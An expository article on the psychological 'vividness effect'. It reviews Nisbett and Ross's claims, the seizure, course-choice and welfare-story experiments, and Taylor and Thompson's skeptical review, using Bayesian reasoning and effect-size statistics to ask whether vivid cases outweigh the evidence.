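# The vividness effect: do concrete examples sway judgment more than their evidence warrants?

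## What vividness is and what would count as an effect

The vividness effect is the supposed tendency of concrete, emotional or easily pictured information to sway people's judgment more than dry information does, even when the dry information is better evidence. The social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave the idea its best-known form in their 1980 book *Human Inference*. Two years later Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little sign of the effect, and psychologists have disagreed about it since. Some of the disagreement arises because the name covers two claims that need different experiments. Researchers also have to say how much influence the information warranted before they can call its influence excessive.

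The usual illustration, which goes back to *Popular induction* (Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues, 1982), is about buying a car. A buyer has seen a survey of several hundred owners in which some model does well, but drops the plan to buy one after an acquaintance describes one that fell apart. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) retells the story with a buyer who overhears a stranger complaining about his Volvo. He adds that the same complaint from a brother or close friend would probably count for even more. Yet the complaint only increases the survey's sample by one, as he points out in the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*.

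Suppose the survey covers 900 cars, of which 90, or 10.0%, broke down. Adding the acquaintance's car makes it 91 out of 901, or 10.1%, so the buyer's estimate should rise by a tenth of a percentage point. A buyer who comes away from the conversation thinking the rate is 30% has reacted as if they had heard about roughly 257 Volvos, all of which broke down.

### The definition

Nisbett and Ross define information as vivid to the extent that it engages the emotions, is concrete and easy to picture, and is close to a person in time, in space or to the senses. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, call this the widely used definition. Researchers call the dry, abstract material they compare it with "pallid". Most everyday examples of vivid information have all three qualities, which makes it easy to overlook that information can have one without the others.

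Emotional interest depends on the listener. A woman who learns that she carries a gene that raises her risk of dementia in old age will care a great deal, even though the information is abstract and the event is decades away. A stranger reading the same sentence may not. Information can also be concrete without stirring any feeling. A museum catalogue entry for an old brass hinge, four inches long, green at the edges and missing one of its six screws, gives a clear picture of a distant object that hardly anyone cares about. A reading of 46% humidity in the room where one is sitting is about as near in time and place as information can be, but it is neither moving nor easy to picture. Sensory proximity also covers the difference between seeing something oneself and hearing about it from someone else.

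An experimenter can make a message "vivid" in different ways. Blondé and Girandola list studies that added pictures, swapped abstract words for concrete ones, replaced statistics with narratives, or gave people information directly instead of secondhand. These methods may not all work the same way.

Nisbett and Ross's definition of vivid information, that it is likely to hold attention and excite the imagination, already includes a claim about its effect on people. If a message only counts as vivid once it has held someone's attention, then "vivid messages hold attention" is true by definition and no experiment can test it. Experimenters avoid this problem by fixing the features of the message in advance, and careful ones then ask readers how vivid it was. "Pallid" in this literature often means only "less vivid than the other version". In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*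 (Smith and Shaffer, 2000), readers rated the two vivid messages 7.93 and 8.07 on a nine-point scale, and the pallid one 6.40, well above the middle of the scale.

Vividness here is a property of information. Psychologists also use the word for a trait of people, how clearly they can form mental images, but that is a separate subject.

Vividness is easy to confuse with salience, which means standing out from the surroundings. One line of red type in a black-and-white table of repair costs is salient but not vivid. A gruesome crash report is vivid even in a folder of forty like it, where it doesn't stand out. Vividness also differs from relevance. A photograph of a Volvo crushed by a falling tree is vivid but has no bearing on how often gearboxes fail.

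In practice, vividness, salience and quantity of information tend to occur together. In *Beyond the Obvious*, Pham, Meyvis and Zhou (2000) manipulated vividness in three studies and salience separately in a fourth. In one of the vividness studies, students imagined that they had won a holiday and could swap it for another winner's. Their own prize came with a brief, flat description. The other prize, a cruise, came with three sentences of facts and a paragraph from a trusted friend about what it had been like. People who rated the two descriptions said that the cruise drew more of their attention (4.64 on a scale where 4 meant equal attention). The vivid option was therefore also more salient, and its description was longer. This did not harm the study, which was about how people with strong mental imagery use information, but testing the effect of vividness alone would require descriptions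 matched for length and facts.

### Two claims under one name

Nisbett and Ross wrote that vivid, concrete information influences people's inferences and actions more than "pallid and abstract propositions" do. Researchers can test that claim in two ways.

A same-content comparison gives two groups the same message, one in vivid form and one in pallid form. In practice the content is only approximately the same, and some experiments come closer than others. Smith and Shaffer's message on drinking is a typical example. The pallid version stated that alcohol reduces reaction time and so increases the chance of an accident. In one vivid version, the slowed reactions led to "bloody, bone-crushing accidents"; in another, reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". The first vivid version differs slightly in content, since "bone-crushing" indicates that the accidents are severe, which the pallid version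 does not. The phrase "to a snail's pace" adds an image and almost nothing else.

In a case-versus-statistic comparison, people get a story about one instance and a numerical summary of many, and the experimenter measures which influences them more. Freling (2014) likewise distinguishes anecdotal information about a specific instance from statistical information that summarises a series of instances, and notes that anecdotes are usually concrete and emotionally interesting. But a case can be pallid ("owner 412: gearbox failed, second year") and a statistic can be vivid (a photograph of a car park with 900 Volvos in it, ninety of them on tow trucks), so an experiment that compares a moving story with a dry percentage varies both the number of instances and the vividness.

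Suppose buyers all read the survey and then hear about the acquaintance's Volvo. Half of them hear one flat sentence, and the other half hear about the smoke, the tow truck and the ruined holiday. If both halves estimate 30%, one case has outweighed the survey's 900 and the manner of telling made no difference, so the case-versus-statistic claim is true of these buyers and the same-content claim is false. If the estimate is instead 10.1% after the flat sentence and 12% after the graphic version, vivid telling has an effect, but buyers still rely mainly on the survey.

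A single case can sway people more than a summary for reasons other than vividness. They may distrust the survey, not know what to do with a percentage, or have a poor feel for sample size. Kornblith (1993), in *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground*, lists among people's reported failings that they draw confident conclusions about whole populations from extremely small samples. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, found that brief training in the law of large numbers (the larger the sample, the closer it tends to come to the population) made people reason statistically more often and better. If such training stopped buyers from following the acquaintance, they had probably been misjudging sample size, and a less vivid account would have misled them just as much.

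### How much influence is too much

The most popular explanation of why vividness might matter is that vivid examples are easier to remember. *Judgment under Uncertainty (1974)*, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, described how people use availability, the ease with which something comes to mind, to judge how frequent a class of things is or how plausible a development is. Tversky and Kahneman thought this shortcut saved effort and usually worked, but it goes wrong when people remember some instances better than others. Say a man has known 20 Volvo owners, two of whom had breakdowns. He remembers both breakdowns, because they made good stories, but only six of the 18 owners whose cars didn't break down. From the eight owners he remembers, he puts the breakdown rate at 25%, when the rate among all 20 was 10%.

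The base rate is how common something is in the whole group to which a case belongs. A well-known exercise in *Judgment Heuristics and Biases* concerns a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says that it was Blue. In tests, the witness gets the color right 80% of the time. Many people first answer that there is an 80% chance the cab was Blue, which ignores the base rate of 15%. In 100 such accidents, with each company's cabs involved in proportion to their numbers, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Green cabs blue. Of the 29 cabs he calls blue, 12 (41%) are Blue.

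The witness's testimony has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here that is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Multiplying the starting odds of 15 to 85 by 4 gives 60 to 85, which is again 41%. The evidential weight of a piece of information is the change in belief that it justifies, as measured by this ratio, and excess influence is any change beyond that. A juror who starts at the base rate of 15% and ends at 80% has moved 65 points. The testimony justified about 26, so the other 39 are excess. The witness is not especially vivid, and excess influence has many causes, so finding it does not show that vividness produced it.

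To do the same calculation for the Volvo, suppose the true breakdown rate is either 20% or 10%. One breakdown is twice as probable if the rate is 20%, so the acquaintance's story has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the higher rate. The survey, with 90 breakdowns and 810 sound cars, favors the lower rate by roughly 220 trillion to one. Adding the story reduces that to about 110 trillion to one. No real survey is a perfect random sample, and nobody should be that certain about a car's breakdown rate, but the survey is still much stronger evidence than the story.

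Even the ratio of 2 assumes that the buyer came across the acquaintance's car by chance. Lawson (2009) distinguishes two ways of finding a robin with an invented substance, plaxium, in its blood. Someone who picks robins and then tests their blood learns how common plaxium is among robins, whereas someone who picks animals with plaxium and then finds that they are robins learns about animals with plaxium. People who talk about their cars at parties often do so because the cars broke down. If the buyer would have heard such a story whatever the true breakdown rate, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the story deserves no weight.

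When two messages carry exactly the same facts, they have the same evidential weight, so any difference between the groups that read them comes from the form. That difference does not show that the vivid group overreacted. If the facts justify a shift of ten points, and pallid readers move four while vivid readers move nine, then vividness has had an effect and the vivid readers are closer to the right answer. Heuer's example of smoking among doctors may be like this. Twenty years after the US Surgeon General's report linked smoking to cancer, the radiologists who examined lung X-rays every day smoked least, and doctors in other fields were more likely to smoke the further their specialty lay from the lungs. Heuer attributes this to personal experience outweighing statistics that every doctor knew. He may be right, although lung specialists differ from dermatologists in more than what they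 see at work. If he is, the vivid experience pushed doctors toward the conclusion that the statistics already supported.

To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert the results into an effect size, usually d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. In Smith and Shaffer's experiment, readers of the pallid message later recalled 4.17 arguments on average, and readers of the "bone-crushing" version recalled 6.46. The spread within the groups was about 2.44, so d is 2.29 divided by 2.44, or 0.94. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the "bone-crushing" version remembered more than about 83% of the pallid message's readers did. Readers of the "snail's pace" version recalled 4.18 arguments, for a d of practically zero. Each group had only 14 or 15 people, so the 0.94 could plausibly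 be anything from about 0.2 to 1.7. These scores also measure memory, and a reader can remember an argument without believing it. Even for judgments, d would not show whether vividness swayed people more than the evidence warranted, because it only compares the two groups with each other.

### When one case deserves weight

Heuer advises analysts to give little weight to anecdotes unless they know them to be typical, and perhaps none where better aggregate data exist. This is about right for estimating a rate from a good survey, because one more case barely changes the estimate. He also grants that a person's own observation should usually outweigh a secondhand report or an abstract theory, and people often learn correctly from single instances. Kornblith thinks the pessimistic research on human inference is one-sided partly because it neglects such successes, and he repeats a colleague's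 retort to Nisbett and Ross: "If we're so dumb, how come we made it to the moon?"

One case can settle whether something is possible. If a manufacturer claims that its parked cars never catch fire, a single fire in a parked car refutes the claim, because the claim is universal. Nisbett and Ross used the term "man-who" syndrome for remarks like "I know a man who smoked three packs a day and lived to be ninety-nine". That man would refute the claim that heavy smoking always kills early, but no doctor claims that, and his case is almost no evidence against a claim about rates.

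A case can also reveal a mechanism. Suppose a mechanic takes the acquaintance's Volvo apart and finds that the fuel line rubs against a bracket, and that every car of that year has the bracket in the same place. The buyer has now learned something about all of those cars from one. It would be a mistake to count this as just the 91st breakdown in the survey, because the information comes from the inspection and the cars' shared design.

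Sometimes the case comes from a more relevant group than the survey does. Say the 900 cars all belong to people in mild climates, while the buyer lives where the roads are salted all winter. She thinks it equally likely that salt makes no difference, leaving the breakdown rate at 10%, and that it raises the rate to 40%, so her estimate is 25%. Then her neighbor's Volvo, driven on the same roads, breaks down. A breakdown is four times as probable if salt matters, so she should now be 80% confident that it does. This time, one car justifies raising her estimate by nine points, to 34%.

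## The case that concrete cases outweigh statistics

Nisbett and Ross also explained why vivid information should sway people too much. The parts of that explanation can fail separately, so it helps to lay out the argument of *Human Inference* as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People pay more attention to vivid information than to pallid information, and think about it more.
2. As a result, they store it better and recall it more easily.
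3. The information that people recall most easily weighs most in their judgments.
4. Vividness is a poor guide to evidential weight.
5. So people give vivid information more weight than it deserves, and their judgments go wrong.

The first three premises are psychological. A researcher can test premise 1 by timing how long people spend on each version of a message, and premise 2 with memory tests, which psychologists have run many times. Premise 3, the availability shortcut, is harder to test because a reader may remember an argument well as a result of finding it convincing. To show that memory drives judgment, a researcher has to change what people remember and check whether their judgments change too.

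Premise 4 is the normative one. Supporting it requires a standard for how much a piece of information should count, such as the likelihood ratio, and facts about the information people meet in daily life. Experiments on how people react can't supply either. Burning a hand on a stove is vivid, and it is also excellent evidence that the stove is hot. If most vivid information were like that, premises 1 to 3 could all be true and people would be better off for it. Cases like the car buyer's show that vivid information can be weak evidence, but a handful of memorable examples can't show how often it is.

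Even if premises 1 to 3 are true, the effect on judgment could be tiny. Suppose vividness correlates 0.5 with attention, attention 0.5 with recall, and recall 0.3 with judgment (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If vividness has no other route to judgment, its correlation with judgment is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.075. An experimenter would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A small experiment that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence against the premises. If it found a large effect, that would suggest something besides attention and memory was at work.

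Three experiments by Nisbett and his collaborators did much to make the argument persuasive. In each, the researchers gave people cases, statistics or both and recorded what people concluded or chose, without measuring the steps in between.

### Predicting who will help

The first experiment grew out of attribution theory, the study of how people explain behavior. Harold Kelley formalized the theory in 1967, and Nisbett and colleagues describe it in *Popular induction* as treating ordinary people as lay scientists. A lay scientist who wants to know why a man ran out of a building should ask what everyone else did. If they all ran too, the cause is probably something in the building. Psychologists call information about what other people did "consensus information", and it is a base rate for behavior.

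Nisbett and Borgida (1975) tested whether students use statistics about a group's behavior to predict what individual members did. They described an older experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, in which participants sat in separate booths and talked over an intercom until one of them seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. According to a retelling on the blog *way we are* (2012), four of the fifteen participants responded at once, five came out much later and six never left their booths. Nisbett and Borgida told some students these results and told others only the procedure. The students then watched short, bland interviews with two people who had supposedly taken part, and predicted what each had done.

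Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) report in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that knowing the results made no difference to the students' predictions. Ignoring the results is hard to defend. A student who knows only that a man took part should estimate a 4 in 15 chance, or 27%, that he helped at once. To raise that to even 50%, the interview would have to be 2.75 times as likely to come from a prompt helper as from anyone else, and small talk about hobbies is not such strong evidence. Fifteen people is a small sample, so the true share of prompt helpers could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. But students who began by expecting almost everyone to help should still have lowered their estimates a good deal.

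Nisbett and Borgida also tested whether students would infer the group's behavior from individual cases. Another group of students learned the procedure but not the results, watched the interviews with two pleasant people, and then heard that neither had helped. They readily concluded that helping had been much less common than they would have thought.

This second inference is less clearly a mistake. A student who considers every share of helpers from 0% to 100% equally likely should lower her estimate from 50% to 25% after learning that two participants picked at random did not help. A student who is as confident as if he had already watched eight people out of ten help should lower his only from 80% to 67%. So the right amount of generalizing depends on how firm the student's earlier opinion was, and on whether the experimenters picked the two at random or chose them because they had not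 helped. The failure to use the fifteen results is much better evidence of an error than the readiness to use the two cases.

Vividness is also not the only possible cause of that failure. Kahneman and Tversky had already proposed in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people predict by representativeness, picking the outcome that best resembles their impression of the case, with little regard for prior probability. A pleasant young man resembles someone who helps, so they predict that he helped. The impression need not be vivid. In one of their experiments, people predicted a student's grade average from a very pallid piece of information, a score in the 90th percentile on some test. They predicted about the same well above average grades whether the test measured concentration or sense of humor, even though they did not regard a sense of humor as a good guide to grades.

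In another of their experiments, people read a deliberately uninformative sketch of a man called Dick, who came from a group of either 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They put the chance that he was an engineer at about 50% in both cases. With no sketch, they used the proportions correctly, so even a dull description was enough to displace the base rate. The same effect could explain Nisbett and Borgida's finding, because their comparison varied whether students knew the results, not how vividly the two participants were presented.

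Students may also have doubted that the fifteen participants were typical. Wells and Harvey (1977) raised this objection and found that consensus information had more influence when people were told the sample was random. That accounts for some of the neglect, though a student who distrusted a sample of fifteen had even less reason to rely on two interviews.

Nisbett and Borgida also asked students to explain why a participant who never helped had behaved as he did. Students blamed his personality just as much when they knew that most others had been equally unhelpful. In *Behavioral Consensus Information Affects People's Inferences about Population Traits*, Windschitl and Wells offer a good defense of what looks like the same error. Across two scenarios with 84 participants, they too found that telling people how most others had behaved didn't change their views of the individual, but it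 had a robust effect on what they assumed about the average person. Someone who hears that most participants ignored a seizure can conclude that most people, including this man, are callous. That conclusion may be uncharitable, but it uses the statistic, and Windschitl and Wells point out that it breaks no rule of Bayesian reasoning.

Their defense holds for the explanations but not for the predictions. A student who has decided that most people are callous should expect the man in the interview to be callous too, but Nisbett and Borgida's students did not expect this.

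Later experiments show that consensus information can matter under some conditions. In *Does group discussion facilitate the use of consensus information* (1990), Wright, Christie and Luus gave people seven minutes to discuss a case in a group, think about it alone, or read other people's answers. Only those who had discussed the case used the consensus information. In *Use of consensus information in causal attributions* (1976), Feldman and colleagues had 60 undergraduates judge why someone had picked one item from a set. Other people's choices counted for more when the students saw them one after another rather than all at once. Nisbett and Ross could cite this result as support, since choices seen individually are more like a series of cases. The choices also, quite reasonably, counted for more when students could not see the items for themselves.

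Statistics do not always sway judgment much more when they point to a cause. In *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982) had people read about an experiment by Darley and Batson in which theology students passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students in no hurry, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who were late. The result clearly pointed to hurry as the cause, but readers gave it only a little weight when they predicted who would help in similar situations.

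### Choosing courses

Borgida and Nisbett (1977) studied decisions that students cared about rather than predictions. Undergraduates at the University of Michigan who planned to study psychology chose which courses they wanted to take. One group first saw earlier students' average ratings of the courses on a five-point scale. A second group listened to a panel in which a few students talked briefly about each course, and a control group got neither. The panel's comments shifted choices substantially toward the courses the speakers recommended. The average ratings had much less influence, even though they summarized the opinions of far more people.

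Researchers still cite this experiment as evidence for the power of concrete examples. Kim et al. (2017) list it among studies in which concrete examples affected judgment more because they are "more salient, memorable, or convincing". If the comments were more salient or memorable, that fits Nisbett and Ross's argument, but if they were more convincing, participants may have been right to give them more weight.

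Unlike an average rating, a spoken comment usually includes a reason. Suppose a statistics course has an average rating of 3.5 because half the class loved the mathematics and gave it a 5, while the other half hated it and gave it a 2. If a classmate says "it's all proofs", a student who likes mathematics can infer that she would probably give the course a 5. She should trust the comment over the average, even if the classmate says it in a monotone.

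The design does not rule this out, because the panel and the table of ratings differed in how many people's opinions they reflected, whether they gave reasons, whether students heard or read the evaluations, and whether another student was in the room. Any of these differences could have affected the choices. A student might trust someone she has just met over an anonymous average, or might want to take the courses that people like the panelists take. To isolate vividness, Borgida and Nisbett would have needed a group that read the same reasons in a plain written list. To test whether people neglect large samples, they would have needed a summary of the reasons that many students gave, with a count for each.

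The students also may not have chosen badly. In the seizure experiment, the fifteen results gave a figure to compare the predictions with. An equivalent test for courses would measure students' satisfaction at the end of term, and it would show that following the panel was a mistake only if those who did so were less satisfied than those who followed the ratings. Students with unusual tastes might well have been more satisfied after following the panel.

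The practical point about advice is still fairly robust. A few minutes of conversation influenced students who were making a real choice, while average ratings alone had little effect.

### One welfare recipient and one prison guard

Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) dealt with the problem of reasons differently, by telling some people how typical a case was. In their first study, people read a magazine-style story about a woman living on welfare. Some were told that she was typical of welfare recipients, some that she was atypical, and some nothing about her typicality, according to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*. In the second study, people watched an interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal, again with different information about how typical he was. Everyone then gave their opinion of welfare recipients or prison guards in general.

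People who saw the humane guard thought better of guards in general than those who saw the brutal one. Warning them that the guard was atypical made little difference.

Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to showing excess influence directly. An atypical case shows that such people exist, but it should barely change an opinion about the average. Suppose readers think welfare recipients average 4 for responsibility on a seven-point scale, and have never imagined one who rates a 1. If they then learn that 1% of recipients do, their estimate of the average should fall by 0.03 points, which is too little for any questionnaire to detect.

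The readers may have had good reasons to draw on the story. "Atypical" is vague, and a woman can be atypical in how long she has been on welfare but typical in how she spends her money. Readers might also have assumed that the story mattered because psychologists showed it to them before asking about welfare recipients. People normally assume that what someone tells them is relevant to the question that follows. The study could have reduced both problems by saying exactly how the woman differed from other recipients and by presenting the story in what looked like an unrelated task.

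A more serious problem for Nisbett and Ross is that the comparison between typical and atypical cases does not vary vividness. Everyone who read about the woman read the same vivid story, and only the information about how typical she was changed. The comparison therefore tests whether people adjust for a biased sample, and there are good explanations for why they don't that do not involve vividness. According to *Beware of samples!*, people draw reasonable conclusions from the samples in front of them but cannot notice and correct for how those samples came about. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) discuss the related idea that people generalize automatically from individuals to broader populations, and ask whether scientists do so too. On either account, a dry two-line entry in a case file would also shift opinions, and a warning would not undo the shift.

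Wells and Windschitl warn in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that when an experiment uses a single example of a category, any result may come from some peculiarity of that example. This problem applies here too. Welfare stories differ in length, sympathy, detail and much else besides vividness, so a study built on one story can't show which feature caused the result. When Wells and Windschitl asked undergraduates, graduate students and 48 psychology faculty members to evaluate experiments, the participants tended to miss this problem unless it was fairly obvious. So psychologists, too, generalize from one case without asking whether it is typical. The guard study is less exposed to the criticism because it used two contrasting guards and opinions moved in opposite directions.

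### If the rival explanations are right

If all of these objections succeed, the students in the seizure experiment predicted by resemblance, the students choosing courses learned something useful from the panel, and the readers of the welfare story generalized as they would have from any case, vivid or not. None of the three experiments would then show that vividness changed anyone's judgment. They would provide no evidence about the same-content claim, which Taylor and Thompson soon cast doubt on, and premises 1 to 3 would need other support.

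The claim that cases outweigh statistics would still hold in a narrower form. In the seizure experiment, people failed to apply a relevant statistic to an individual about whom they knew almost nothing else. Resemblance explains this failure but does not justify it. In the welfare and prison studies, people generalized from a case even after being warned that it was atypical, but the warning was vague, so it is somewhat unclear how large a mistake they made. The course experiment shows a difference in influence but no clear mistake.

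Nisbett also went on to study the limits of these failures. By 1983, critics had argued that the researchers were wrong about the correct rules of inference, that the experiments worked like optical illusions with little bearing on ordinary life, or that people were sensibly saving effort. Nisbett and colleagues rejected all three criticisms but conceded that people often do reason statistically. For example, nobody thinks a student is brilliant for getting an A+ on an exam on which no one scored below A−, because the class's results show that the exam was easy. Likewise, a grandfather sounds reasonable if he says he can't understand why all nine of his grandchildren are boys, but odd if he has only three. If boys and girls are equally likely, the probability that all are boys is 1 in 512 for nine grandchildren and 1 in 8 for three.

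Nisbett and colleagues concluded that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see how the sample arose and what part chance played. This is easy with an exam because "hard exam" and "easy exam" are familiar ideas. Students had no equally familiar idea to help them infer from "four out of fifteen helped" that it was hard to help in that situation. If that was their difficulty, describing the two participants less vividly would not have improved their predictions, but explaining why so few people had left their booths might have.

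## Taylor and Thompson's review and the doubt it raised

Nisbett's three studies left open whether vividness changes people's judgments when the facts stay the same. By 1982 other researchers had run many relevant experiments, which Taylor and Thompson reviewed in "Stalking the elusive 'vividness' effect" in *Psychological Review*. They sorted the experiments by how the researchers had made the information vivid.

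An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a town council wants residents to support replacing the old water pipes, and its pallid leaflet reports that corrosion has reduced water quality. The council could make its message more vivid in five ways:

- write that rust has turned the bathwater brown (concrete instead of abstract wording)
- add a photograph of the bath (pictures)
- have an engineer deliver the message on video instead of in print
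- let residents run the tap and see for themselves (direct experience)
- tell the story of one family on Mill Street instead of reporting test results from 600 homes (a case history against statistics)

Except for the family's story, these are all roughly same-content comparisons, but only the change of wording comes close to keeping the facts fixed. The photograph also shows how brown the water is, and a resident who runs her own tap learns about her own pipes. With video, the problem is instead that a viewer can't go back over a difficult argument as easily as a reader can, and that an engineer talking at a desk may be less vivid than a well-written page. Smith and Shaffer include comparing video with print among the questionable methods in the studies that Taylor and Thompson reviewed.

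The vivid version had no consistent advantage in these same-content experiments, many of which found no difference. Taylor and Thompson concluded that the laboratory effect is "weak if existent at all" (p. 172), but limited this conclusion to the effect "as it has been studied to this point". According to Blondé and Girandola, Taylor and Thompson attributed the mixed results mainly to the many imprecise ways researchers had made messages vivid.

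That variety strengthens the verdict in one respect. Photographs and videos have different flaws as tests, so no single flaw is likely to have hidden a large effect across all the methods. But a single verdict on "vividness" could miss a smaller effect that only some methods produce. If photographs persuade people and videos do not, for example, the verdict will be wrong about photographs.

### Why case histories were an exception

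Case histories did tend to sway people more than statistics. Taylor and Thompson did not count this as evidence for the vividness effect, because they thought it happened because people make poor use of statistics. If so, a case history would have more influence than statistics even if it were told flatly.

The usual experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it sets a vivid case against a flat statistic. Suppose the council tries four leaflets, and residents then rate the need for new pipes from 0 to 10. These invented ratings show what each explanation predicts:

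| Leaflet | People underuse statistics | People overuse vivid information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42 of 600 homes failed the test" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A map of the 600 homes with 42 brown taps | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| "One home on Mill Street failed the test" | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| The story of the Mill Street family and their brown bathwater | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An experimenter who compares only the flat statistic with the family's story will find 4 against 6 whichever explanation is right. Comparing the flat sentence about Mill Street with the full story is more useful because the two have the same content. The other groups of experiments in Taylor and Thompson's review mostly made same-content comparisons and found no consistent difference, so Taylor and Thompson's explanation fits the evidence better. Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with the uninformative sketch of Dick also supports it, because people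 neglected the proportion of engineers even though the sketch was pallid too.

One could answer that people underuse statistics because statistics are dull, in which case the neglect is itself a vividness effect. Showing the 42 brown taps among 600 on the map would be a natural test of this, but it would also make the proportion easier to understand. If ratings rose, the council would not know whether residents had found the number more vivid or had understood it for the first time.

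People also take statistics into account. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, studied how people judge a risk when they have both a base rate and stories about single cases. When people rated the probability, their answers mainly followed the base rate. The stories had their strongest effect on a non-numerical measure of risk, which was also the best predictor of what people intended to do.

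A resident who has just read that 7% of homes failed can copy that figure onto a probability scale and still call the risk "high" because of the family on Mill Street. This may or may not be excess influence, because "risk" covers how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is, and people can learn from a story how bad the outcome is. Someone who learns that brown water means a week of stomach cramps has a good reason to rate the risk higher while leaving the probability at 7%. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would have to give everyone the same facts about the harm and vary only the vividness of the story.

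### Why the laboratory might hide the effect

Taylor and Thompson took seriously the possibility that vividness matters in ordinary life but that experiments remove its influence. Their main argument was that vivid messages may be better at getting people's attention when many things compete for it, as they do outside the laboratory. In most experiments, people have nothing else to look at and know they are supposed to concentrate on the message, so a pallid message gets about as much attention as a vivid one.

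Suppose 1,000 people walk past a poster about the water pipes. A vivid poster gets 400 of them to read it and a pallid one gets 100, and each version persuades 5% of its readers. On the street, the vivid poster persuades 20 people and the pallid one persuades 5. In a laboratory where all 1,000 people read the poster they are given, either version would persuade 50. The experimenter would correctly report that the posters are equally convincing, but the council would still be right to print the vivid one because more people would read it.

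If vividness works like this, the laboratory results are weak evidence about the first premise of Nisbett and Ross's argument, that vivid information gets more attention. Their conclusion changes, though. People who read the vivid poster gave it no more weight than other people gave the pallid one. They could still form mistaken beliefs if they mostly notice vivid information, because their sample of the facts would be biased. A resident who has read every story about brown bathwater, and none of the test results, will overestimate how common it is unless she allows for how she came across the stories. Rereading the stories more skeptically won't give her the test results she needs.

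The attention argument can be tested because it predicts that vivid messages should have an advantage when people are free to ignore them. Frey and Eagly tested this in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages* (1993), using recorded messages on two social issues, one of which was whether airlines should publicize terrorist threats. Some participants knew that they were expected to pay attention. Others came across the message seemingly by chance and could attend to whatever they liked. In this second condition, the vivid messages were less memorable and less persuasive than the pallid ones. According to Smith and Shaffer, a second experiment replicated the finding, which surprised Frey and Eagly because they had expected vividness to help in that condition.

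A defender of the attention argument could reply that someone who half hears a recording has already been exposed to it, whereas the vividness of a poster on the street affects who takes in the message at all. The reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim to situations in which people choose what to read or hear. A researcher could test this narrower claim by leaving vivid leaflets in some waiting rooms and pallid ones in others, and later asking everyone who waited there for their views, including those who never picked up a leaflet.

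Experiments might also miss an effect because it is delayed. Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment in which vividness had no immediate influence on judgment but had some later. If that is typical, researchers who ask for opinions straight after the message will usually find no effect. They could easily test this by asking again a few days later.

The complaint that the vivid messages in these experiments were not vivid enough is harder to test. Smith and Shaffer, who attribute it to Sherer and Rogers, report that most vividness studies did not check whether participants found the vivid version more vivid, so the complaint is often fair. But a defender of the vividness effect can make it after any null result. Even if participants rated the vivid leaflet 8 out of 9 for vividness and the pallid one 6, the defender can say the gap should have been wider.

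Nisbett and Ross's definition makes this even easier, because a defender of the effect can say that a message that did not move people was not "emotionally interesting" and so was not vivid. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, an article on terrorist propaganda, avoids the problem by defining vividness as a property of the message alone, namely how specific it is about individuals, their actions, the context and the outcome.

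Defenders could make their complaint testable by saying in advance how much the effect should grow as the gap in ratings widens. If experiments with a four-point gap don't then find larger effects than experiments with a one-point gap, the complaint fails. Even if it passed this test, it could not explain every result. As Smith and Shaffer point out, weak manipulations should push the effect toward zero but not reverse it. Yet vivid messages were significantly less persuasive than pallid ones in Frey and Eagly's experiments and in earlier work by Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*.

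### How small experiments can hide an effect

Vote counting, in which a reviewer counts how many experiments found a statistically significant difference, can mislead badly. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Whether a real effect passes this test depends heavily on the number of participants.

Suppose vividness does shift attitudes, with a d of 0.3, about the average that Blondé and Girandola found when they later pooled experiments. The average reader of the vivid message then agrees with it more than about 62% of the pallid message's readers do. An experiment that gives each version to a separate group of 30 people has only about a 21% chance of finding a significant difference. About four of 20 such experiments will find one, so a reviewer who goes by the majority will conclude that vividness has no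 effect.

More experiments of the same size would make this mistake more likely. With 20 experiments, the chance that more than half are significant is below one in a thousand, and with 100 it is practically zero. Pooling the data works much better. The 20 experiments together have 600 readers for each version, and an estimate based on all of them would probably fall between 0.19 and 0.41.

Even four significant results out of 20 can be good evidence that the effect exists. If vividness did nothing, 20 experiments would produce four or more significant results in its favor only about once in 700 tries. This assumes that researchers published every experiment they ran. If they ran 100 and left 80 null results unpublished, the chance of getting at least four such results without any real effect would be about one in four.

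Blondé and Girandola's table of studies includes four of their own experiments with French students, which make a good real example. Each compared a picture with text, or a photograph with a scientific diagram, and measured attitudes:

| Students | Effect size d | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.54 | No |
| 93 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 77 | 0.45 | No, but very nearly |
| 142 | −0.02 | No |

The experiments with 42 and 93 students found the same effect, but only the larger one counts as a success. A vote counter would record one success and three failures. Averaging the four results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an effect of about 0.3, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. But the largest experiment found no effect, so the effect may depend on something that differed between the experiments.

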